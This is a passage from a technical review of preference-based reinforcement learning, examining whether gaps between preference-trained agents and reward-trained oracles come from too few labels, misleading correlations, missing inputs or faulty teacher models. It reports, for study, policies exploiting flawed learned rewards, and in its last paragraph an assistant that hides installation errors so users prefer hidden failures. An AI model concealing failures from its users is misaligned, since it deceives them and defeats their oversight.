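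Even so, PEBBLE had already matched its oracle on Walker, Door Open and Button Press, the three tasks on which Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with A-PARL. A smaller label budget would explain why PEBBLE fell well short of the oracle in their plot. A different version of the tasks or a shorter training run might also explain it, but the earlier result makes it hard to argue that PEBBLE's strategy must leave a gap on these tasks.

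### Earlier sweeps on robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues had varied the number of labels in 2017, with a different learning algorithm. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, five runs each. On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Agents trained with 1,400 labels performed slightly better than the one trained on the true reward.

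These rewards were unusually easy to learn because they were all polynomials of degree two at most in the quantities that the agent observed. Christiano and colleagues remark that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. A few hundred bits of feedback can largely determine a few dozen coefficients, but they determine less of a reward that depends on what is happening in a video image.

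The results on seven Atari games were mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached that level. The Breakout agent scored about 20, or 50 "with enough labels", so more feedback still helped.

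The Atari reward model trained on only the 3,000 most recent labels, so that new ones would have enough weight. Once the total passed 3,000, further labels replaced old ones instead of adding to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the agents would have done with a larger training set, so the last two games are not clear evidence of an error that more labels can't fix.

### Getting more out of a few hundred labels

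If a shortage of labels causes the gap, a method that gets more out of each label should narrow it. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two such methods to PEBBLE and leaves the rest unchanged.

SURF first adds pseudo-labels. At each feedback session, it also draws unlabeled pairs of segments from the replay buffer, 10 or 100 times as many as the teacher labels. It trains the reward model on the model's own guess about a pair only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, 0.99 on some tasks and 0.999 on others. SURF also crops the segments. When the teacher has compared two 60-step segments, it cuts a piece of 45 to 55 steps from each and assumes that the teacher's preference still holds.

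Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, giving both methods the same number of real labels. SURF did better on all six and matched soft actor-critic on four. One of the four was Window Open, where SURF used 400 labels and PEBBLE was far behind. On Walker, they compared the two methods at 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. SURF did better throughout, and its advantage was largest at 50 and 100, as one would expect if too little feedback were the problem.

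Cropping helped on Walker even without pseudo-labels. It only produces altered copies of segments the teacher has already judged, so it can't make the data any fresher. PARL's argument about stale comparisons therefore doesn't explain that part of the gain.

A pseudo-label is the reward model's own guess, so it adds no information about the teacher. It can still help by making the model treat similar behavior consistently, including behavior the teacher never saw. SURF's success therefore suggests that PEBBLE had not used all the information in its 400 labels. That number was too small for PEBBLE's method, but not necessarily for the task.

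The accuracy of pseudo-labels is limited and depends on the task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pseudo-labels generated from a handful of real labels with those of a scripted teacher. They matched the teacher's 93% of the time on Door Open and 97% on Drawer Open, but only 67% on Sweep Into, compared with 50% expected by chance. Sweep Into was also one of the two tasks with PEBBLE's largest feedback budgets.

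The missing labels can also come from a different source. *Preference VLM* (2025) combined human feedback with feedback from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. On five Meta-World tasks, the method matched or exceeded PEBBLE with half as many annotations.

Park and colleagues point out that PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to match the oracle on Window Open, about six times as many as SURF, but this overstates the saving because PEBBLE's labels compared shorter segments. Its 2,500 labels compared pairs of 10-step segments, covering at most 50,000 steps of behavior, while SURF's 400 labels compared pairs of 60-step segments, covering at most 48,000. Measured in steps, the teacher judged about the same amount of behavior in both cases. The direct comparison at 400 labels doesn't have this problem. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) similarly notes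 that, with equal budgets, a person who compares pairs has to assess twice as many trajectories as a person who rates them one at a time.

### Recent label sweeps

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the label budget with a newer method, testing 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels on two Meta-World tasks, Door Lock and Window Open. The method chooses pairs of segments for the teacher to compare in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions. It also rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states similar to those the teacher has preferred.

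On Door Lock, the stronger version of SENIOR succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts with 250 labels, so an agent trained on the true reward could do little better. The other methods needed 1,000 or more labels. That version of SENIOR also uses a bilevel update of the reward model, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement. But the version built directly on PEBBLE has no such update, and it averaged 86% success over six tasks, against 53% for PEBBLE with the same amount of feedback.

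PEBBLE's results on Window Open in three papers form a rough sweep over the number of labels. It succeeded in 20% of attempts with 250 labels in Ni and colleagues' experiments, was still far behind the oracle with 400 in Park and colleagues', and matched the oracle with 2,500 shorter comparisons in Lee and colleagues'. The setups differ too much to draw a curve through these points, but the results are consistent with a shortage of labels.

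Ni and colleagues also found that the competing methods did not always improve with more labels. They suggest that other ways of choosing queries introduce noisy feedback. But their scripted teacher always preferred the option with the higher true reward, so the labels were correct. With five runs per setting, some of the drops in performance may be due to chance.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) used up to 5,000 labels on Walker. They modified PEBBLE to learn from five simulated experts and estimate how far to trust each one. Reliable experts always preferred the higher true reward, adversarial experts always gave the wrong answer, and others answered at random. When at least four of the five were reliable and none was adversarial, returns were fairly high at 500 labels, kept rising, and largely leveled off by 2,000 to 3,000.

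That sweep includes no oracle run. In a separate test on Walker, though, the method held a return of about 950 out of a maximum of 1,000 with only two reliable experts out of five. On Cheetah, with one of four experts answering at random, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. On Sweep Into, with one of four experts always wrong, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the oracle.

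### Preference PPO had more labels and still fell short

The main problem for the shortage explanation comes from the experiment that best supports it. Besides PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues ran an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, which they called Preference PPO because it trained its policy with the on-policy algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). On the three locomotion tasks, they gave it 1,400 or 2,100 labels, deliberately more than PEBBLE had, but it could not match PPO trained on the true reward.

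The shortfall isn't explained by PPO needing many more environment steps than soft actor-critic, because the oracle in this comparison also used PPO, and Lee and colleagues compared the levels the two agents eventually reached. The number of labels alone doesn't explain it either, since 1,400 were enough for PEBBLE on the same tasks.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a certain number of labels is simply enough for a given task. It helps PARL less than it may seem to, because PARL's objection applies to both Preference PPO and PEBBLE and so can't explain why only one of them matched its oracle.

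A defender of the shortage explanation could reply that Preference PPO needed more than 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues tested only two label budgets, too few to show where the method levels off, and did not look for the point at which it would catch up. On-policy methods also don't always fall far short. Christiano and colleagues trained their robotics agents with trust region policy optimization, an on-policy algorithm closely related to PPO. With 700 labels, these agents nearly matched agents trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. Their tasks were different, so this result makes the reply plausible but does not confirm it.

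The reply is hard to refute, though, because one can always say that a method needed more labels. It can be tested only if there is a reason why the same number of labels would help Preference PPO less. One possible reason is that, in Lee and colleagues' experiment, Preference PPO started without PEBBLE's exploration phase, so its first queries compared the aimless movements of an untrained robot. When they added that phase, performance improved on Walker and Quadruped. Better early queries may explain the improvement, but the exploration also gave the policy a head start.

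In their later benchmark, B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave both methods and both oracles the exploration phase and used the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks, so the quality of the early queries probably isn't the whole explanation. The methods also differ in how the policy learns from the reward model, which affects how well the policy exploits that reward and what behavior the teacher judges.

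### Labels that carry little information

A method can thus be short of information without being short of labels. Information theory gives a rough way to tell the two apart. If a teacher gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a label carries

$$1 - H(\varepsilon) \text{ bits}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

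An error-free label carries one bit. A teacher that errs 10% of the time provides about 0.53 bits per label, so at least 2,600 of its labels would be needed to convey as much as 1,400 error-free ones. Random answers carry no information, but a teacher that is always wrong still provides one bit per label if the learner knows to reverse its answers.

Hosseini and colleagues' experiment shows this last effect. With two reliable experts and three random ones, their agent scored 263 on Walker after 500 labels. When an expert that was always wrong replaced one of the random ones, the agent scored 533. This difference was unusually large, since the average gain at 500 labels over four such pairs of expert groups was 98 points, and one pair showed no gain. By 3,000 labels the difference had closed, as the extra labels made up for what the random answers lacked. In a group where adversarial feedback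 dominated, however, more labels did not bring the usual improvement.

Real people fall between these extremes. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, 5,500 human labels were often about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they worked better.

An error-free label can also carry little information if the reward model could have predicted it. When the model gives one segment a well-calibrated probability of 0.88 of being preferred, the label provides $H(0.88)$, or about 0.53 bits, on average. At 0.993, it provides only 0.06 bits. A thousand comparisons between falling over and walking would mostly confirm what the model had learned from the first few dozen. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour,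 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose comparisons, and reports that a small number of queries gave results competitive with learning from the true reward.

How the teacher answers also affects learning. On Quadruped, PEBBLE and Preference PPO learned less from B-Pref's error-free teacher than from either a teacher that declared near-equal pairs a tie or one that skipped some queries. The error-free teacher has to choose even when a pair is nearly equal, and though its choice is correct, it may teach the reward model a difference that hardly exists.

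Counting bits leaves out what the information is about. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, with about 5,000 labels on the Atari games. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. An untrained player seldom wins a point, so thousands more comparisons of its play would probably have added little information about how to win one.

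## The case that some reward errors survive any number of labels

More labels help only if they contain information the reward model lacks. If every comparison fits both the true reward and a wrong one, more comparisons of the same sort will not distinguish them. Labels also cannot correct a reward model that lacks an input on which the true reward depends, or one fitted under a wrong assumption about what the teacher's answers mean. An agent trained on a reward model with any of these faults would fall short of the oracle policy however many queries the teacher answered, and a better optimization scheme might not help either.

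### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies such errors in simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. An appendix adds Lunar Lander, where a small spacecraft must land.

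The main experiments were generous to the learner. The teacher made no errors, and the reward model received every quantity that the true reward depends on. It also received irrelevant quantities, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. In Reacher, the true reward is

$$r = -\lVert x_{\text{fingertip}} - x_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

so only the distance to the target and the effort of the action $a$ matter. The distractors were the angles of the joints, the speeds at which they turn, and the target's coordinates.

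The researchers took an expert policy and made it act at random with probabilities between 0 and 1 to get behavior of varying quality. They then labeled every pair among 40, 120 or 324 of the trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labels. A new agent trained on the fitted reward for a million steps. The table gives the average true return over three runs, with the success rate in parentheses where the task defines one. The accuracy is the share of 1,770 held-out comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly after training on the largest set.

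| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | Oracle policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 (4%) | −11.9 (5%) | −42.7 (10%) | −5.6 (83%) | 96.6% |
| Feeding | −153.0 (6%) | −45.4 (44%) | −27.4 (60%) | 128.9 (99%) | 97.6% |
| Itch Scratching | −56.6 (0%) | −68.0 (0.3%) | −47.2 (1%) | 248.4 (97%) | 92.8% |
| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 | 94.3% |

The reward models correctly predicted more than 90% of new comparisons, yet all the policies fell far short of the oracle. Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain this, because the agent on Reacher successfully optimized a bad reward. Its reward model, trained on 52,326 labels, gave the agent's policy a return of 45.0 and the oracle policy only 3.4.

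The policy trained on the learned reward folded the Reacher arm up and spun it. In the training data, fast-turning joints went with slightly higher true reward, and the reward network had learned a small bonus for speed. The policy spun the arm far faster than any training trajectory had, and at that speed the bonus outweighed everything else in the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, performance improved drastically.

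Removing distractors didn't help on Feeding, where the error involved a quantity that does affect the true reward. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face. The true reward penalizes the distance $|d|$. In front of the face, $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a network that has learned to reward higher $d$ predicts the same preferences as the true reward. Behind the head, $d$ is positive, so the true reward falls as $d$ increases, while the learned reward keeps rising. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the trained robot moved its spoon toward the mouth and then on behind the patient's head.

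### How far the label counts support the claim

Reacher's success rate is still 10% after a 67-fold increase in labels, but this is weaker evidence against a shortage of feedback than it seems, because all 52,326 labels compare the same 324 trajectories. An error-free teacher's labels follow from its ranking of the trajectories, and a ranking of 324 items contains at most about 2,240 bits. The smallest label set comes from a ranking of 40 trajectories, which contains at most about 160 bits. By this measure, the information grew only 14-fold, and comparisons of new trajectories might have improved the reward model more.

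Feeding also improved steadily with more labels, as the shortage explanation predicts. In a fifth task, HalfCheetah, a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. More labels improved the learned reward there but did not steadily improve the policy. With 780 labels, the learned reward ranked the trained policy above the oracle policy. With 52,326, it ranked them correctly, giving the oracle policy 816 and the trained policy 191. The trained policy's true return, however, was 1,627 with 780 labels, 2,968 with 7,140 and only 1,237 with 52,326, compared with 3,447 for the oracle policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the poor result with the most labels to the reinforcement learning, which failed to exploit a reasonable reward.

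In the experiment that best supports the third view, the learner could not observe the food in the Feeding task. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, because it could feed the patient without observing the food. A preference-trained agent succeeded 4% of the time, because its reward model's inputs included the spoon's position but not whether any food had spilled. When the reward model could observe the food, the success rate was 97%. That is well above the 60% in the table, so the setups must have differed in some other way too. No number of labels can teach a network to reward something its inputs contain no information about, which theorists would call a failure of realizability.

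Itch Scratching is a less clear-cut case. The network had all the necessary inputs, but the true reward combines contact, movement since the last contact and a limit on force. Adding labels, enlarging the network and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The reward model could apparently represent the right function but did not learn it.

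A defender of PARL could object that this is an extreme case of stale comparisons, because the teacher never judged the learning agent's behavior. Tien and colleagues tried fresh queries in a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled all pairs among them and all pairs with the older trajectories, and updated the reward model and the policy. Performance remained poor. But they kept the old labels and didn't include the gradient term that PARL adds, so the test is evidence only against adding fresh labels, the simplest remedy for staleness.

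### Teachers that give wrong answers

B-Pref's faulty teachers introduce errors into the labels. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and Preference PPO did fairly well as long as the answers were correct, even if the teacher skipped queries or declared ties. Both methods often did poorly with the two teachers that sometimes gave wrong answers. One flipped 10% of its answers. The other chose at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives when the true rewards are multiplied by a rationality constant $\beta$, here set to 1. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher would toss a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the error-free teacher.

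The errors of the $\beta = 1$ teacher should average out, because the reward model assumes exactly this kind of teacher. With enough labels, the learned reward approaches the true reward up to a constant, provided that the network can express it and the comparisons cover the relevant behavior. The teacher errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, and how often it errs shows how similar they are.

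Random flips also average out, at least for the ordering. If the teacher answered the same query three times and the program took the majority, the error rate would drop from 10% to 2.8%. More labels are less likely to correct the sizes of the rewards, because this teacher is right 90% of the time whether the margin is tiny or enormous. By contrast, B-Pref's short-sighted teacher would repeat the same wrong answer every time. It gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment get about 65% of the weight.

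The two teachers that hurt performance most visibly make errors that more labels should largely correct. Lee and colleagues used at most 2,000 labels on Walker and Quadruped and 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks, so the poor results may reflect a shortage of labels. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the network toward 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0 to make it less confident in each label. It barely helped on Walker with 500 queries and the teacher that flips its answers.

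Tien and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the averaging argument. They used the same kinds of faulty teacher and found that policy performance fell sharply while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. With the $\beta = 1$ teacher, more data appeared to make the problem worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. On Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels when compared on the training behavior (0.136 against 0.165 on a standard measure of distance between reward functions). It was farther away on the behavior that reinforcement learning then produced (0.164 against 0.130). Averaging corrects errors about behavior that the teacher has compared many times, but the trained agent may behave differently.

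### What perfect labels leave open

Even unlimited error-free labels may not determine the best policy. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues prove this with a gamble in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that yields $w$ half the time and $-10$ otherwise. The risk is worth taking only if $w$ exceeds 10. But a teacher who compares outcomes without error always ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. Every label therefore fits both values, even though the safe action is best when $w$ is 9 and the risky one is best when $w$ is 11.

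A teacher with $\beta = 1$ would eventually reveal the answer through its mistakes. It would prefer safety to a win about once in 8,000 comparisons if $w$ were 9, and about once in 60,000 if $w$ were 11. Oddly, a less reliable teacher is more informative here, but learning from its mistakes would take an impractical number of labels.

The undetermined constant is harmless on Walker, but it can also do damage when episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no predicted preference between segments of equal length, but the robot now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the standard way of fitting rewards performed catastrophically in grid worlds whose episodes can end early, unless they corrected for this.

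### People who judge decisions

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people compare segments by adding up rewards. Suppose the same robot starts 3 steps from its goal, and it walks 2 steps toward the goal in one segment and 2 steps away in the other. Both segments total −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

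Their alternative is that people judge by regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behavior. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$. The walk toward the goal ends 1 step away, so its regret is $-3-(-2-1)=0$. The walk in the other direction ends 5 steps away, and its regret is $-3-(-2-5)=4$. Putting negative regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of summed reward gives a probability of 0.98 that a person prefers the walk toward the goal.

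To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average cross-entropy loss in predicting these preferences was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does, but it leaves much of their behavior unexplained.

With about 90 labels or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did, although regret usually scored a little higher. On this task, using the wrong preference model therefore had much the same effect as having too few labels. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without these, it led to policies that did worse than one that acts at random, so the choice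 of comparisons mattered as well as their number.

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines the case where people judge by regret but the program models them as adding up rewards. In the example, the program would learn a reward of 0 for each step toward the goal and −2 for each step away. An agent that maximizes this reward still goes straight to the goal, so the mistake can be harmless. But the constant added to every step's reward is still undetermined. If it happened to be 1.5, a step away followed by a step back would earn 1 point in total, and the robot could pace back and forth forever.

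*SP3O* (2026) objects that regret, as a model of people's preferences, requires them to understand the environment's dynamics as well as have a reward in mind. Someone who can't tell which move in a game is best, for example, can't judge how far a player's move fell short of it. The paper proposes a model between summed reward and regret.

### Recording which policy produced each segment

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that even regret-based methods leave out an important factor, the policy that produced each segment. Its main baseline, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), learns a policy directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. That method scores an action by $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^*$ is the return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterward. But the policy that produced the segment may not behave optimally,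 so Cho and colleagues replace $Q^*$ with $Q^\pi$, the return under the policy $\pi$ that actually acted.

In their illustration, data from a poor policy make one state look preferable, while data from the optimal policy favor another. A learner that assumes the same policy produced both datasets treats the preferences as contradictory and attributes the difference to chance in the environment. More such labels would not resolve the contradiction, because they don't indicate which policy produced the data. Cho and colleagues argue, as the PARL paper does, that the learner must account for where its data came from, but they propose a different remedy. They attach the policy's action probabilities to each segment and use them to interpret the label.

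They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks with fixed datasets of 64-step segments. The hardest setting mixed data from policies of different quality and used each segment in only one comparison. In that setting, the method's success rate averaged 66% over the six tasks, against 40% for the baseline that didn't account for which policy produced each segment. On Bin Picking, the rates were 84% and 18%.

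The comparison with Preference IQL is less favorable to Cho and colleagues' method. Preference IQL fits a reward model by assuming that preferences depend on summed reward, which is the wrong assumption here because the labels were simulated from regret. It still averaged 58%, and it did slightly better than their method on two of the six tasks and clearly better on Door Open, where it led in all four settings. The paper's claim that its method "consistently outperforms" the others is therefore too strong. A correct preference model is evidently not enough for a good policy, and the test can't show whether human labels would favor the method, since no people took part.

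The new method also did better with one comparison per segment than with comparisons between all pairs. Cho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that broader coverage of behavior helps more than dense comparisons. That interpretation fits the concern about Tien and colleagues' 324 trajectories. In a separate test, with data collected during training, the method only matched PEBBLE, though it used far fewer parameters.

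### Labels pooled from people who disagree

So far each teacher has had a single reward in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The labeler's identity is one example.

They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the irrelevant information, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units on average. But 80% of the labels will favor saying nothing, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives mentioning the grant a relative score of $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, and more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

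With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. For an option $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$, it is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited labels on uniformly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak network is to blame. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to trajectories.

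A Borda ranking can place a good compromise below a strategy with lower total utility. An example in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compares three strategies on three queries. One comes second every time and has the highest total utility. Another comes first twice and last once, and wins the Borda count by 4 points to 3.

A better method of fitting the same comparisons cannot always avoid the problem. If low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, every label would stay the same, but mentioning the grant would be worth −0.4 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the ranking by average utility. They can identify it if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

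Hidden context of this sort and judging by regret both matter when training on human labels, but neither can explain a gap measured with a single scripted teacher that adds up the true reward. For experiments like PARL's, the more relevant possible causes are misleading correlations, missing inputs and any systematic faults the researchers built into the simulated teacher.

### Better queries and richer feedback

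Some of these errors last only as long as the teacher keeps answering the same kind of question. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a large box. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can fit all the labels by color alone, and will then choose a small red box over a large blue one. No number of additional comparisons of this kind would help, but one comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would distinguish a preference for large boxes from a preference for red ones.

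That remedy requires someone to suspect that color is the problem. Hwang and colleagues instead ask the teacher for a short reason for the preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the program splits its representation of each trajectory into a part along that vector and a part at right angles to it. Training then pushes the reward model to base its preference predictions on the part that matches the reason. In simulated robot tasks, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate when the correlations changed, and doubled policy performance on new tasks.

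Unlabeled data can help as well. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a language-based reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods, where the other four always came from the same category, such as fruit. The model learned to choose whatever wasn't fruit, and on other categories its accuracy was often no better than the 20% expected by chance. It learned the right rule when unlabeled examples from the new categories were added to its training.

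When people don't judge as the program assumes, researchers can change people's answers instead of the program. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by summed reward or by regret, and their answers then closely followed the chosen model. But when the same people applied their training in a new setting, the effect disappeared for one of the models, possibly because the task was too tiring. Rewording the question was easier but had significant effects only in some cases.

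To handle hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on chatbot data in which some labels favor helpfulness and others harmlessness, with nothing in the data marking which was which. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. A version of the new model that ranked responses by their worst plausible score did so on 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

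This reveals disagreement but not how much each person cares, because comparisons don't record that. Numerical ratings could provide this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting utilities directly by least squares converges to the average utility, even with hidden context. But people would then have to rate their preferences numerically on a scale that means the same to everyone, and comparisons are popular largely because they are easier to give than numbers.

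## Whether the training objective still matters when labels are unlimited

Suppose a preference-trained agent has none of the faults in the previous section, so its teacher sees everything, follows the Bradley-Terry model and answers unlimited queries, and its reward model can express the true reward. PEBBLE would still fit that reward model to old comparisons and leave out the reward's effect on the behavior being compared, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an "incorrect objective". Under these conditions, though, the ordinary objective is correct and the one they propose is slightly wrong. Their criticism is stronger when labels are limited or another of these conditions fails.

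### Why the source of the comparisons drops out

With unlimited labels, the average log-likelihood that the reward model maximizes is

$$\sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\,\big[\,q_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-q_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\,\big],$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the share of labels that compare segments $i$ and $j$, $q_{ij}$ is the teacher's probability of preferring $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the reward model's prediction of that probability. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $p_{ij}$ is $q_{ij}/p_{ij} - (1-q_{ij})/(1-p_{ij})$, which is zero only when the prediction equals the true probability. A reward model that can express the true reward can make all the predictions right at once. It then maximizes every bracket, and the shares make no difference.

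Suppose segments A, B and C have true returns of 3, 2 and 0, and the teacher prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. A fit that reproduces both percentages must place A one point above B and B two points above C, whether 99% of the labels compare A with B or only 1% do. The policy affects the data only by changing the share of labels each pair gets, so ignoring that influence does no harm here.

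The correct probabilities are also enough to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) briefly explains why. Each difference in return corresponds to exactly one probability in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probabilities determine all the differences. The differences then determine the returns up to an added constant, which does not change which policy is best on Walker.

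The result they explain comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which also covers the case where the teacher compares only whole episodes. The reward of a single step is then less certain, because a penalty for leaving a state can cancel a bonus for entering it. Adding such bonuses and penalties, called potential shaping, never changes which policy is best.

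The teacher doesn't have to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects the segments. *ResponseRank* (2025) traces this condition to classical work on the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, A must be 3 points above C even if no query compares them directly. For neural networks the condition is only a guide, because the network also generalizes between similar segments.

Long chains can be fragile, however. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), people prefer option $i$ to $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ to $j$ 2% of the time, which implies that they prefer $i$ to $j$ 67% of the time. If a model learned 99.99% instead of 99%, the implied figure would be 99.5%, and if it learned 98.01%, the figure would be 50%. Unlimited labels remove such errors, but they remain in real training runs.

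A method can even choose all its queries without using a learned reward. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that first collects pairs of trajectories that differ in as many informative ways as possible, and only then asks people for labels. If the true reward is linear in known features, the method provably finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal using a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The reward model doesn't affect which data the method collects, so a bilevel objective would have no such dependence to capture.

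The unlimited-label term $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\infty)$ in the earlier breakdown of the alignment gap is therefore zero for PEBBLE under these conditions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* treats identifiability as a property of the preference model, not of the learning algorithm. Ordinary fitting will find the reward if the labels determine it, and no objective can recover it from those labels if they don't, although a better objective could lead the method to choose different queries.

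### Conditions that experiments often violate

The error-free teacher common in simulated experiments doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a reward model would need an infinite difference in reward to match such a teacher's certainty exactly, so no finite rewards maximize the likelihood. In practice, the network's limits keep the difference finite. For example, PEBBLE's tanh function keeps the predicted total rewards of two 50-step segments within 100 of each other.

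Under such a limit, the share of labels each pair receives matters again. Suppose an error-free teacher ranks A above B above C, and the network's returns must lie between 0 and 10. The fitted returns are then 10 for A and 0 for C. B's fitted return is 5 if half the labels compare A with B and half compare B with C, but about 7.3 if 99% compare B with C. Only the order of the true returns affects these values. A gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has an expected fitted return of 6, so it looks better than B with the even split and worse than B with the 99% split.

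Order alone isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. Skalse and colleagues establish this more generally. Order can be insufficient even without chance. If an episode has two halves and the teacher compares only halves, it might rank an excellent half above an ordinary one and an ordinary one above a poor one. That ranking doesn't determine whether two ordinary halves are better than a poor one and an excellent one. If an ordinary half is worth 1 and a poor one 0, the two ordinary halves are better when the excellent half is worth 1.5, but not when it is worth 3.

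This partly supports Chakraborty and colleagues. With an error-free teacher, the choice of policy that supplies the comparisons can matter even when labels are unlimited. But this doesn't show that the current policy is the best source, because the shares it produces are no better a guide to B's true value than those from any other policy.

The teacher also has to see the behavior it is judging. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error may assume that the installation worked, and so prefer a hidden failure to a visible one. With unlimited labels, the ordinary method still learns to rate behavior by how good it looks to the user. Even if the learner knows exactly what the user believes, the labels may leave enough ambiguity about the true reward to permit arbitrarily bad policies.

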